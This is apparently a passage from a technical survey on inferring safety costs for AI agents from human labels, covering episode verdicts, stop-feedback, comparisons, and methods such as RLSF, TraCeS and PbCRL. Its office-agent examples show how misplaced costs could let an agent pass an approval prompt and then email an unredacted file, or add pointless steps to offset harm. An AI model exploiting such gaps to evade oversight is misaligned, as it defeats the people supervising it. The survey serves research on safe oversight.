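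Assuming independence also helps. Sabato and Tishby cite a 1998 theorem by Blum and Kalai showing that, when a bag's instances are independent draws from one distribution, learning from bags is as easy as learning from instance labels with random errors in one direction. But an agent's steps are rarely independent. For example, an agent may ask for approval because it is about to delete something, so the two actions often occur together.

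### Tests that have to follow a path

Standard group testing lets the tester pool any items together, but an agent's episode has to follow a path through its environment, so some combinations of steps are impossible. The closest exact results concern communication networks, where engineers send packets along routes and see only whether they arrive.

*Network Capability in Localizing Node Failures via End-to-end Path Measurements* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2015) assumes that a path fails if and only if at least one node on it has failed. Engineers can then distinguish two possible sets of failed nodes exactly when some path passes through one set but not the other. If at most one node has failed, they can always locate it when every node lies on at least one path and no two nodes lie on exactly the same paths. If we treat episodes as paths and actions as nodes, deleting and asking violate this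 condition when they always occur together.

Up to k simultaneous failures can be identified if, for every node v and every set of at most k other nodes, some path passes through v and avoids the whole set. When v is sound and the failed nodes are those in the set, this path shows that v is sound. The same condition with k − 1 in place of k is necessary.

Knowing a limit on the number of unsafe actions helps identify them. Suppose that "delete, ask" and "delete, redact" are both unsafe and that none of the three actions has appeared in a safe episode. The firm can't tell from the labels alone which actions are unsafe, because the cause could be deleting, or it could be both asking and redacting. If the firm knows that only one action is unsafe, it must be deleting.

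Ma and colleagues also show that more control over the routes makes failures easier to locate. In an example with four nodes that can fail, three fixed routes locate a single failure reliably only within a group of three nodes. If the engineers can choose any route without loops, six routes locate every combination of up to three failures. If loops are also allowed, the engineers can test each node separately.

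An agent that simply follows its policy resembles the network with fixed routes. In that network, let q be the smallest number of other nodes that together touch every path through a node v. Engineers can always determine the state of v if at most q − 1 nodes have failed, but they cannot guarantee it if more than q may have failed. For an action that occurs only alongside deletion, q is 1. Finding q is computationally hard in general, but a greedy algorithm gives bounds.

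*On Fundamental Bounds of Failure Identifiability by Boolean Network Tomography* (Bartolini, He and colleagues, 2019) bounds how many nodes a given number of paths can identify. Each node must lie on a different, non-empty set of paths, so m paths identify at most 2ᵐ − 1 nodes. With state-action pairs as nodes and episodes as paths, locating a single unsafe pair in an office with 1,000 pairs would take at least ten episodes.

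Ten episodes are far too few if the episodes are short. For episodes of 20 steps, Bartolini and colleagues' bound for paths of limited length gives a minimum of 96. With 96 episodes, at most 96 pairs can have a pattern consisting of one episode. The other 904 must each occur in at least two, so the pairs need at least 1,904 appearances in total, and 96 episodes provide 1,920 steps. With 95 episodes, there would be too few steps.

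These are minimum numbers. Cheraghchi, Karbasi and colleagues (2010), in *Graph-Constrained Group Testing*, prove how many tests are enough when each test is a random walk on a graph. With n nodes, of which at most d are defective, the number of tests is of order

d² T² log(n/d),

where T is the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps after which a random walk has forgotten where it started. The best known general design without path restrictions needs about d² log(n/d) tests, so the restriction costs a factor of T². On well-connected graphs, T grows only like log n.

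The theorem assumes an undirected graph in which all nodes have a similar and sufficiently large number of neighbours. The walks have a set length, which is shorter when there are more defects or the graph mixes slowly. If the walks start from designated nodes, those nodes must not be defective. Under these conditions, the tests can, with high probability, identify every set of up to d defects. If each walk has to continue until it reaches a fixed end node, the bound grows with d³ instead of d².

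*Unconstraining graph-constrained group testing* (2018) found that tests on random connected parts of a graph often did much better than tests along random walks and came close to unrestricted tests. An agent could imitate these tests only if it could backtrack to cover every branch.

Agents often can't return to an earlier state, and this is probably the most serious difference between an agent and a network. Once the agent has deleted the backup, it can't get back to any state in which the backup existed. The office is then a directed graph, so Cheraghchi and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it.

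The assumption of few defects is also doubtful. If deletion is unsafe in 100 of the office's 200 states, d is 100 and d² is 10,000. Ignoring constants, the bound then exceeds the 1,000 state-action pairs, so the firm would do better to label every pair directly. Finally, running an unsafe episode outside a sandbox may destroy a real backup, whereas sending a packet through a broken router does no further damage.

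### Learning from segments: RLSF

An agent with continuous states rarely visits exactly the same state twice, so it can't keep a list of cleared pairs. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, train a classifier instead. Their algorithm, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect episodes.
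2. Select the episodes with enough *novel* states, meaning states unlike any that the evaluator has seen. A hashing method called SimHash groups similar states together.
3. Show each selected episode to the evaluator, divide it into segments of k steps, and ask for a label on each segment. A segment is unsafe if any state in it is unsafe.
4. Copy the label of each segment to all its steps, and train the classifier on these step labels.
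5. Assign a cost of 1 to every step that the classifier considers more likely unsafe than safe, and update the policy to keep the total cost within a known limit.

With k equal to the length of the episode, the evaluator gives episode labels. With k = 1, they are step labels.

Copying each segment's label to its steps, as in step 4, mislabels the harmless steps in unsafe segments. The more natural method is to multiply the estimated probabilities that each step is safe and compare the product with the segment's label. But over long segments, the product can approach zero even when each step is very likely safe. If each of 500 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being safe, the product is below 1 per cent. When Chirra and colleagues tried this method, the training signal quickly vanished or exploded.

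With copied labels, the best estimate of the probability that a state-action pair is safe is simply

g / (g + b),

where g is how often the pair occurs in safe segments and b is how often it occurs in unsafe ones. A truly unsafe pair never occurs in a safe segment, so its estimate is 0 and RLSF always flags it. RLSF also flags a safe pair if more than half of its occurrences are in unsafe segments. All the errors are therefore false alarms, and a policy that keeps within the limit on the learned cost also keeps within it on the true cost. This guarantee assumes correct labels, a classifier that finds the best estimate, and data that cover every pair.

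RLSF is stricter than the labels require. Suppose an agent asks for approval in 30 safe episodes and 70 unsafe ones. One safe episode is enough to clear asking for approval, but RLSF estimates the action's probability of being safe at 0.3 and flags it, which contradicts the labels of all 30 safe episodes. The advantage is that a few labelling mistakes do little harm. If an evaluator wrongly labels one episode with a deletion as safe, a rule that clears every action in a safe episode would allow deletion, while RLSF would still flag it.

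More data can make these false alarms rarer, as Chirra and colleagues expect, but only if the mix of episodes changes, for example because the agent learns to avoid deletion and asks in more of its safe episodes. More episodes in the same 30-to-70 mix would leave the estimate at 0.3. Chirra and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that works against such a change, in which a policy avoids steps whose cost RLSF overestimates and so never collects the labels that would correct the estimate.

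Novelty sampling reduces the number of labels needed. In Chirra and colleagues' comparison, it beat random selection and selection by the classifier's uncertainty with a similar number of queries, about 2,000. But it may miss some informative episodes. In the office example, "read, ask, send" answered the question although all three actions had occurred before. RLSF would skip an episode that combined familiar states in a new way, even if its label could rule out a suspected cause of an unsafe verdict.

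The tests of RLSF used 14 simulated tasks, with a script in place of human evaluators. In seven tasks, one label covered a whole episode of 500 or 1,000 steps. The table compares RLSF's results on four of these with the best run of a standard algorithm that was given the true costs.

| Task | Episodes labelled | Unsafe steps, RLSF | Unsafe steps, true costs known | Reward, RLSF | Reward, true costs known |
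|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 1.9% | 0.4% | 36.4 | 45.3 |
| Car Circle | 1,063 | 0.54% | 0.84% | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,113 | 0.06% | 0.42% | 2,113 | 2,787 |
| Walker2d | 4,170 | 0.05% | 0.16% | 2,783 | 2,947 |

RLSF kept violations low but earned less reward, as expected from a method that errs towards false alarms. The comparison slightly disadvantages RLSF because its figures are averages over six runs. Raising the cost limit to offset the false alarms improved performance in Car Circle, but the safety guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate of cost, which nobody knows in advance.

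The costs learned from whole-episode labels in Point Circle also worked for a robot with a different body. With them, the robot took unsafe steps 0.18 per cent of the time, compared with 0.63 per cent when trained on the true costs, though it again earned less reward. This is a mild test of a change in environment, because the task and the boundary the robot had to not cross stayed the same.

Chirra and colleagues used step labels in the other seven tasks. Four involved small obstacles that the agent touched only briefly, so it was hard to infer from a long segment's label which steps were unsafe. The other three were driving tasks in which an untrained agent was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe, as in Sabato and Tishby's counterexample. With step labels, the evaluator in Point Goal labelled 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or about 7.9 million steps, which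 is too many for people to label without a script.

### Stopping at the first unsafe step

Someone who watches a run live can provide more information than a single verdict by stopping the agent at the first unsafe step. The stop labels that step unsafe and every earlier step safe. For example, if the agent reads, deletes and is about to ask, a stop at the deletion labels reading safe and deleting unsafe. Stops can therefore distinguish deleting from asking even if the agent always does both.

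In the ranking by Skalse and colleagues, stop-feedback lies between step labels and episode labels, because step labels determine the stop and the stop determines the episode's verdict. Stop-feedback doesn't show whether a step is safe if that step occurs only after an unsafe one. If a supervisor always stops the agent at the deletion, nobody learns whether the firm would also object to emails sent without a backup, so the feedback still can't distinguish rule (1) from the lockdown rule.

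A stop may also come too late to identify the decision that caused the harm. In the full-disk example, a supervisor who reacts only when the clean-up script deletes the backup in effect labels the decision to start the script as safe.

In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) try to trace the danger back to earlier steps. Their method, RCI, learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, whereas RLSF and TraCeS collect new labels during training. Each unsafe recording ends at its first unsafe step. After each step, a neural network predicts from the episode so far whether the episode will end in a violation. The change in the prediction is the cost of that step, and a correction at the last step makes the costs add up to exactly 1 for an unsafe episode and 0 for a safe one.

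Suppose the predictions for a three-step unsafe episode are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The first two steps get costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The last gets 0.5 for the rise in the prediction plus a correction of 0.2, so the three costs add up to 1.

Gelo and colleagues prove that the new costs leave the set of acceptable policies and the best policy unchanged, however bad the predictions are. The proof uses only the episode totals, so it does not show that the method assigns costs to the right steps. It also assumes that costs are added up without discounting. If later costs counted for less, moving cost to an earlier step would change the total.

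The benefit has to come from easier learning, which the experiments test. Gelo and colleagues used a simulated highway and a simulated robot arm, with 5,000 recorded episodes for each. A program stopped the car when it came within 0.2 units of another vehicle, and the arm when it entered a spherical danger zone. They compared RCI with a method that ignored safety, one that put the whole cost on the final step, and a classifier trained to recognise dangerous steps. They report that RCI reduced violations roughly fivefold.

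The researchers found no statistically significant loss of reward on the highway (p = 0.35), but with five runs per method the test could easily have missed a real one. RCI was also more robust than the final-step method and the classifier when they moved the stops by up to 15 steps or reversed the labels of 20 per cent of the episodes.

Gelo and colleagues conclude that stop-feedback contains enough information for learning safe policies from recorded data. That seems too broad a conclusion to draw from two tasks in which the danger depends on distance and a program issues the stops. They acknowledge that RCI finds statistical associations, not causes. If the office agent usually asks for approval just before it deletes a backup, the predicted danger will rise when it asks, and RCI will attribute part of the danger to asking. A stop exactly at the deletion had already shown that asking was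 safe.

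## Scores, budgets and comparisons of episodes

Under the any-unsafe-step rule, an episode with one unredacted email gets the same label as an episode with fifty. Other labels depend on how much harm was done. A reviewer may score the total harm in an episode, say which of two episodes did more harm, or reject an episode for exceeding a harm limit. If each step has a harm value and the label depends only on the total, the values of the individual steps can't be fully recovered from the labels.

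### How cost can move between steps

Suppose each episode concerns one client file. The agent reads the file and may redact it, and the episode ends when the agent emails the file or stops without sending it. The firm's true cost is 1 for emailing the file unredacted and 0 for everything else.

Under a rival scheme, emailing the file carries no penalty, whether or not it is redacted. Reading the file adds a penalty of 1, and redacting it or stopping while it is still unredacted subtracts 1.

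| Episode | Firm's costs | Rival costs |
|---|---|---|
| read, send | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| read, redact, send | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| read, stop | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| read, redact, stop | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |

Every episode has the same total under both schemes, so scores for complete runs can't distinguish them. Either scheme will do for training, because every policy has the same expected total under both. But the schemes differ in which steps they flag for intervention. If the firm requires human approval for every step with a positive cost, its own costs trigger the prompt just before an unredacted file goes out. The rival costs trigger it whenever the agent opens a client file, and once someone has approved the reading, nothing stops the agent from emailing the file unredacted.

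The rival is an example of *potential shaping*, which Skalse and colleagues trace to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Then replace the cost c of a step from state s to state s′ with

c + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1. When we add up the new costs, each potential in the middle of the episode appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the ends remain, so the total changes by Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If both are 0, the total stays the same. In the example, the potential is 1 while the agent holds an unredacted file and 0 otherwise. Emailing the unredacted file lowers the potential by 1, which cancels the step's original cost.

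Skalse and colleagues assume endless episodes and a discount factor γ below 1, so the discounted potential shrinks towards 0. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which analyses expert behaviour, gives the form for episodes with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. There, the potential may also depend on the step number, and it must be 0 after the final step.

### Requiring costs to be non-negative

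The rival scheme depends on refunds, so the firm can exclude it by ruling out negative costs. How much this achieves in general follows from the same sums. Assume no discounting, and let Φ be 0 at the start and end of every episode. From any state s onwards, the new costs add up to the old remaining cost minus Φ(s). Since that sum can't be negative, Φ(s) can't exceed the smallest cost that may still follow. Up to s, the new costs add up to the old cost so far plus Φ(s), which can't be negative either. Therefore

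−(least cost of reaching s) ≤ Φ(s) ≤ (least cost still to come after s).

After reading a file, the agent has incurred no cost and can still finish without any, so Φ must be 0 in that state. This rules out the rival.

Other rival schemes remain possible because a penalty can be moved to a step after the harm. Suppose every episode starts with one backup, only the agent can delete it, and the episode ends when the agent logs off. A penalty of 1 for deleting the backup gives the same totals as a penalty of 1 for logging off without a backup, and neither scheme has a refund. An approval prompt based on the log-off penalty would appear only after the backup had been deleted.

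Cost can also move from the harm itself to the earlier step that makes it unavoidable. If a clean-up script always deletes the backup, the firm can assign the cost to starting the script or to the deletion. Assigning it to the start is arguably the better guide here, since that is the last point at which anyone can prevent the loss.

### What scores and comparisons leave open

Skalse and colleagues prove what remains ambiguous about a reward when people give exact scores or compare two pieces of behaviour. The results also apply to costs, because a cost is a negative reward. Some theorems concern complete episodes, and others concern *fragments*, which are stretches of consecutive steps from anywhere in an episode.

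For noisy comparisons, the theorems assume that people usually prefer the cheaper option and make more mistakes when the costs are close. If the totals are C₁ and C₂, the probability of preferring the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(C₂ − C₁))),

where β measures how consistent the labeller is. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, also called Boltzmann noise. With β = 1, a labeller prefers the cheaper option 73 per cent of the time when the costs differ by 1, and 88 per cent of the time when they differ by 2.

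| What people provide | What stays ambiguous with unlimited labels |
|---|---|
| Exact totals of episodes | Potential shaping that leaves every total unchanged |
| Noisy comparisons of episodes | The same, and adding one constant to every total |
| Noiseless comparisons of episodes | The same again, and the scale of all costs; possibly more |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing about any step that can occur |
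| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale of all costs; in some environments, everything except their order and which are zero |

Labels on complete episodes also reveal nothing about steps that no episode can reach.

A constant added to every total matters more for safety than for reward. An agent that only has to find the policy with the lowest total can ignore the constant, because adding 10 to every total doesn't change which policy is lowest. But a firm that wants to keep the total below a limit needs to know the actual total. Comparisons can show that one run was worse than another without showing whether either stayed below the limit.

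Fragments reveal more because they can stop partway, before a later step cancels the change in potential. The proof uses the shortest fragments of all, comparing a single step with an empty fragment whose cost is 0. If a share p of answers prefer the empty fragment, the cost of the step is

(1/β) ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose that β is 1 and that people prefer doing nothing to sending an unredacted file 73 per cent of the time. The cost of sending it is then ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If people are split 50–50 between doing nothing and reading the file, the cost of reading it is 0. Under the rival scheme, the 73 and 50 per cent figures would be swapped, so these two questions are enough to distinguish the schemes.

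### How mistakes reveal magnitude

According to the table, noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity than noiseless ones. A labeller who never makes mistakes always picks the run with the lower cost, whether the costs differ by 1 or 100. With Boltzmann noise, the labeller picks that run more often as the difference in cost grows, so the frequency of mistakes measures the difference.

The missing magnitudes can change which policy is best. Suppose no episode contains more than one harmful event, and emailing an unredacted file to outside storage costs 1. Noiseless comparisons of episodes then come out the same whether losing the backup costs 2 or 10. In the full-disk example, the clean-up script has a 30 per cent chance of deleting the backup. If the agent's only alternative is to send the email, the script is better when losing the backup costs 2, since its expected cost is 0.6, but worse when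 the loss costs 10, since its expected cost is then 3. Skalse and colleagues therefore list noiseless comparisons as an exception to their finding that most kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment.

Repeated events can supply some of the missing information. If a reviewer finds one lost backup exactly as bad as two unredacted emails, the penalty for a lost backup must be twice the penalty for an unredacted email. Skalse and colleagues use such a tie to construct an environment in which noiseless comparisons of fragments leave only the overall scale unknown.

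Labellers' mistakes indicate how much worse one run is than another only if the noise has the assumed form. If a labeller picks the wrong run 10 per cent of the time, whatever the difference, we can learn only which run is worse. Even when the noise model is right, large differences are hard to measure. With β = 1, a difference of 10 produces about one reversed choice in 22,000 comparisons, and a difference of 20 produces one in 485 million. The costs of the most serious accidents are therefore identifiable in theory but practically impossible to estimate this way.

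The learner also has to know β. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which studies comparisons from several experts of differing reliability, points out that the choice probabilities depend only on reliability multiplied by the difference in reward. Doubling every cost and halving every labeller's β therefore leaves these probabilities unchanged. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences from people's travel choices, describes the same trade-off between scale and noise.

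If the learner allows for experts who systematically prefer the worse option, the labels don't even determine the sign of the costs. Reversing every cost and treating honest experts as contrary ones fits the data equally well. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, the initial values of the learned reward determine which of the two solutions the algorithm finds. A firm could settle the sign by including one labeller it knows to be honest.

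The comparisons must also link all the episodes into one network. If reviewers compare email incidents only with each other, and backup incidents only with each other, the labels won't show which kind is worse.

### Judging fragments by what could have happened

The result for fragments assumes that people judge a fragment by the cost inside it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that they judge it by *regret*, meaning how far the agent's actions fall short of the best available ones, and reports that regret predicts real people's choices better than total reward does. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) illustrates the difference with two fragments that both have a total reward of −2. One has a regret of 4 and the other has less, so a person who judges by regret will tend to prefer the one with less regret,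 while a person who judges by total reward will be indifferent.

If people do judge by regret, comparisons of fragments no longer identify the costs. A fragment's regret is the sum of how much worse each action is than the best one, and Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping leaves such differences between actions unchanged. Reading the client file has no regret under either the firm's costs or the rival costs, because the agent can still redact it. Sending it unredacted has a regret of 1 under both. The comparisons can't show which costs are right, but they show where the mistake happened, which is more useful for deciding where to place an approval prompt.

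*Models of human preference* proves that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify the set of optimal policies, and that comparisons based on totals are not guaranteed to do so. This is consistent with the theorem that noisy comparisons of fragments identify every cost, because the theorem lets people compare fragments of different lengths, including the empty one. Real comparisons often use clips of equal length. If the firm shows reviewers only pairs of ten-step clips, subtracting 0.1 from the cost of every step lowers both totals by 1 and changes no comparison. An agent trained on these costs could then make up for an unredacted email by adding ten pointless steps. As *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes, such constant shifts are harmless only when something fixes or controls the length of the episodes.

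### Verdicts based on a hidden limit

A reviewer who enforces rule (3), the limit of three emails, can accept or reject each run without revealing the count or the limit. The reviewer labels a run "unsafe" when its total cost exceeds the limit b.

Multiplying every cost and the limit by the same positive number leaves the verdicts unchanged. A cost of 1 per email with a limit of 3 gives the same verdicts as a cost of 10 with a limit of 30. If every episode has ten steps, the firm can also add 0.1 to the cost of every step and raise the limit from 3 to 4 without changing any verdict. The verdicts don't fully determine the relative costs of different actions either. With a limit of 3.5, an email with an attachment can cost 1 or 1.1, because three emails of any kind are still acceptable and four are not. All these schemes predict the verdicts for ten-step episodes correctly, but the one that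 adds 0.1 per step would wrongly reject a 20-step episode with three emails.

Such verdicts are informative mainly near the limit. An episode with 30 emails is unsafe under almost any candidate rule, but verdicts on episodes with three and four emails show where the limit is.

Low and colleagues compared TraCeS with a simpler method that estimates a cost for every step and the limit at the same time. The simpler method subtracts the estimated total from the estimated limit and converts the result into a probability of acceptance. Adding the same constant to the total and the limit leaves that probability unchanged, and they suggest that this ambiguity may explain the method's erratic results.

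### How TraCeS learns from verdicts

TraCeS works with the product of its step factors, so it doesn't need to estimate the limit. A neural network produces the factors as it processes the episode step by step, keeping a summary of what has happened so far. Since no factor exceeds 1, the product can't rise, which matches the assumption that later steps can't undo a violation.

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of step costs. The policy must keep the expected sum below −ln d, where d is the required acceptance rate. As the policy produces new episodes, people label those whose predicted total cost is most uncertain relative to its size, and the network trains again on the enlarged set.

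If the factors for three steps are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.5, the estimated probability of acceptance is 0.485. The costs are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.69, which add up to 0.72. With d = 0.9, the value Low and colleagues used, the limit is only about 0.105.

This limit is stricter than d itself. Suppose the estimator is certain that nine episodes in ten are acceptable and gives the tenth a probability of 0.001. The average probability is just above 0.9, as required. But the tenth episode has a cost of 6.9, so the average cost is 0.69, more than six times the limit. This error favors safety, though the agent may lose some reward.

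Under rule (3), a perfect estimator trained on the opening parts of episodes would assign all the cost to the fourth email, because the product must stay at 1 through the third email and fall to 0 at the fourth. More labels would bring the learned costs closer to this pattern and further from the true costs, which Low and colleagues don't claim to identify.

In four of the 12 test tasks, a simulated robot has to run fast without exceeding a speed limit. In another four it has to circle an area without leaving the boundaries, and in the other four it has to run along an avenue between boundaries. The table compares TraCeS with the method that learns the costs and the cost limit together. The true cost limit was 25 in every task.

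| Task | Episodes labelled, costs and limit together | Average cost | Episodes labelled, TraCeS | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle 1 | 12,000 | 25.3 | 5,830 | 16.2 |
| Point Circle 2 | 12,000 | 22.7 | 5,465 | 19.8 |
| Car Circle 1 | 12,000 | 28.2 | 4,005 | 11.3 |
| Car Circle 2 | 12,000 | 44.0 | 4,341 | 11.9 |
| Ant | 6,000 | 20.3 | 4,657 | 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,000 | 99.7 | 2,749 | 22.4 |
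| Hopper | 6,000 | 284.2 | 2,993 | 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 6,000 | 16.7 | 5,735 | 24.1 |
| Ant Run | 6,000 | 33.3 | 6,521 | 21.4 |
| Ball Run | 6,000 | 35.3 | 2,627 | 24.7 |
| Car Run | 6,000 | 13.3 | 8,832 | 23.3 |
| Drone Run | 6,000 | 18.1 | 3,494 | 13.6 |

TraCeS stayed within the limit on average in all 12 tasks. It needed fewer labelled episodes than RLSF, which is given the limit in advance, in all but the two Point Circle tasks. When Low and colleagues allowed 1,000 labelled episodes per run, TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 in every task, while the method that learns costs and the limit together exceeded 25 in ten.

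The counts understate the labelling effort, because each episode received many labels. The simulator labelled the episode so far after every 20 steps, or every 5 in the avenue tasks. A 1,000-step Ant episode therefore supplied 50 labels, and the 4,657 Ant episodes supplied about 230,000. The counts also exclude the recorded data that Low and colleagues used to pre-train the estimator. Pre-training helped but was not essential, since TraCeS also stayed within the limit in the four tasks where they skipped it.

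Results were weaker when each episode received only a single verdict at its end. Low and colleagues tested this on four tasks with 5,000 labelled episodes each. The average cost was 16.6 in Ant and 6.2 in Car Run, but 26.6 in Ant Run and 50.8 in HalfCheetah. In a test with 1,000 labelled episodes, the average cost in Hopper rose from 18.0 to 33.9 when 5 per cent of the labels were wrong, although the other three tasks stayed below 25.

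The results are average costs, but the labels and the requirement d apply to single episodes. A policy with an average cost of 24.1 may well exceed 25 in many episodes. The tables therefore don't show whether TraCeS reached its target acceptance rate of 90 per cent.

Low and colleagues also ran a small study with human labels. A person watched a simulated two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. The policy learned only from these labels, with no reward for running. Each method received 100 labelled episodes in each of three independent training runs. The person then judged ten new episodes from each run without knowing which method had produced them. TraCeS avoided a fall in 66.7 per cent of these episodes, RLSF in 50 per cent and the method that learns costs and limit together in 33.3 per cent.

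TraCeS leads RLSF by five episodes out of 30, which could easily be chance. The study also provides little evidence about hidden limits, because a single fall makes an episode unsafe. Testing whether people consistently apply a limit on accumulated harm would require a different experiment.

### Why comparisons can underestimate rare, severe harm

TraCeS requires a certain share of episodes to be acceptable. The more common constraint limits the average cost, which also depends on how bad the worst episodes are. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model can rank episodes well but still misjudge how bad the worst ones are.

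One method combines comparisons with safe-or-unsafe labels. It treats a safe label as a judgment that the episode is safer than an imaginary episode exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is set to 0. This removes the unknown constant that comparisons alone leave, so acceptable episodes should have negative total costs and unacceptable ones positive total costs.

The remaining problem is learning how large the totals are. Costs in safety tasks often have a *heavy tail*: a few episodes are far worse than the rest. For example, a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit others soon afterwards. If the limit is 20, nine episodes cost 10 each and the tenth costs 200, the average is 29 and the policy breaks the constraint. Measured from the limit, the true costs are −10 nine times and +180 once. A learned model might give −10 nine times and +30 once. It gets every comparison and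 every safety label right, but its average is −6, so the policy appears safe.

Li and colleagues find that the Bradley–Terry model tends to learn such compressed, roughly symmetric distributions. This doesn't contradict the theorem that Bradley–Terry noise reveals magnitudes, because the labels in their robot and driving experiments contained no mistakes from which to infer magnitudes. A program generated those labels from the true costs, and they state that their method assumes noiseless feedback. Training doesn't supply the missing information either, because once an unsafe episode has a learned cost of 5, the gradient of the safety loss with respect to that cost is less than 1 per cent of its maximum.

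To correct this, Li and colleagues' method, PbCRL, adds a *dead zone* above the limit, so an unsafe episode has to score above a margin δ instead of above 0. With δ = 1 and a learned cost of 1, the upward push on that cost rises from 0.27 to 0.5. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, the learned cost of an unsafe episode is higher with the dead zone than without it after every training step. High costs therefore become more common in the learned distribution. The proof doesn't show that the learned tail matches the true one, and it couldn't, because the labels only rank episodes and mark which ones exceed the limit. The margin has to be tuned. In their tests, δ = 1 worked best, δ = 0.1 was too small, and δ = 2 made the agent too cautious. During policy training, PbCRL adjusts δ so that the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share.

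PbCRL also rewards the cost model for spreading out its predictions, which gives the policy a clearer signal. Each learned-cost method had a budget of 20,000 queries, and PbCRL used 18,000 of its queries before policy training. The table shows the average true cost on six simulated robot tasks.

| Task | Limit | True costs known | Bradley–Terry | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 5.58 | 4.66 |
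| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.91 | 4.62 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 5.89 | 4.85 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

The Bradley–Terry method exceeded the cost limit in five of the six tasks, while PbCRL stayed within it in all six. In Goal, PbCRL earned almost as much reward as the algorithm that knew the true costs (23.4 against 23.5), but in Push it earned a third less. When Li and colleagues left out the last 2,000 queries, the average cost went over the limit in both Goal and Push.

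The results on Button show how the error can go unnoticed. The Bradley–Terry model estimated its policy's average cost at −0.51, just below the learned limit of 0, but the true cost was 50.78, above the true limit of 40. The model predicted labels with 82 per cent accuracy, slightly better than PbCRL's 80 per cent, so a developer who compared the two on accuracy alone would have chosen the one with the less safe policy.

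Li and colleagues also ran what they call preliminary experiments with PbCRL on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, using an existing data set of human preferences. Another language model judged the answers for harmlessness. PbCRL's answers won 82.1 per cent of comparisons, while those of Safe RLHF, an existing method based on Bradley–Terry, won 76.5 per cent.

A firm that has only comparisons and safety labels could also choose a constraint that doesn't depend on the missing magnitudes. In the example with ten episodes, one in ten is unsafe whether the worst one costs 30 or 200 more than the others. The firm can estimate that rate from safety labels, so a limit on it, as in rule (4), needs no model of the tail. But such a limit treats a slight excess and a disaster alike. If the difference matters, people have to report severity directly, for example by counting the lost files or estimating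 the damage.

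## How many episode labels are needed

Episode labels can be enough to find a safe policy even when they can't identify the cost of each step. A firm with a limited budget also needs to know how many episodes people must judge, and whether labelling every step would take less work.

Suppose the firm wants a good policy but doesn't need the rule itself. A policy's *shortfall* is how much worse its expected total is than the best available policy's, and ε is the largest shortfall the firm will accept. The theorems below are about rewards but apply equally to costs.

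### Recorded episodes with one score each

The firm has recordings of past episodes, each with a score for its total harm. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show how to turn them into step-labelled data:

1. Split the recordings into two halves.
2. In the first half, find the step costs whose totals best match the scores, by least squares.
3. Attach these estimated costs to the steps in the second half.
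4. Run any algorithm that learns from recorded episodes with step costs.

Errors in the estimated costs can cancel. If every recorded agent that reads a file also sends it, estimates that are 1 too high for reading and 1 too low for sending still match every score. The firm would then misjudge a new policy that reads files without sending them.

Whether this can happen depends on coverage. For each action in each state, divide how often the new policy takes it by how often the recorded agent did, and let C be the largest result. If the new policy always takes an action that the recorded agent took one time in 50 in the same state, C is at least 50. In the example, the new policy stops after reading and the recorded agent never did, so C is infinite.

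Requiring the recordings to cover whole episodes instead would be far more demanding. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two possible actions each, and the recorded agent chose at random. At each step, each action appears in half of the recordings, so C is at most 2, but each full sequence of actions appears in only one recording out of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

Jia and colleagues prove that covering single steps is enough. With totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's estimated total is at most of order

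H^(3/2) √(C log(|R|/δ) / n),

where n is the number of recordings, |R| is the number of candidate cost functions and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The required number of episodes therefore grows with H³C/ε². Learning from step labels also takes a number of episodes proportional to C/ε² in the worst case, so episode labels are worse by at most a polynomial factor in the horizon. The theorem bounds the error in the total itself, so the firm can also use the estimate to check whether a policy keeps its average cost below a limit.

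The proof uses the fact that a state includes everything that affects what happens next. Consider all the recordings that pass through one state, such as "file open, not yet redacted". Once we know the state, the steps before it don't help predict the steps after it. If the error accumulated before this state varied between recordings, the later errors could not consistently cancel it, and many totals would be wrong. Since the totals are nearly right, the accumulated error must be nearly the same in every recording that reaches the state.

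The remaining errors therefore behave almost like potential shaping, which moves cost between steps without changing any policy's total. States where the errors don't behave this way must be rare in the recordings, and the new policy visits them at most C times as often as the recordings do. The proof applies this factor to individual states, whereas covering whole episodes could require multiplying 20 such factors together.

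The four-step method needs good coverage of every policy the algorithm might return. Jia and colleagues show that a *pessimistic* method, which judges each policy by the least favourable estimate that fits the data, needs good coverage of only the best policy.

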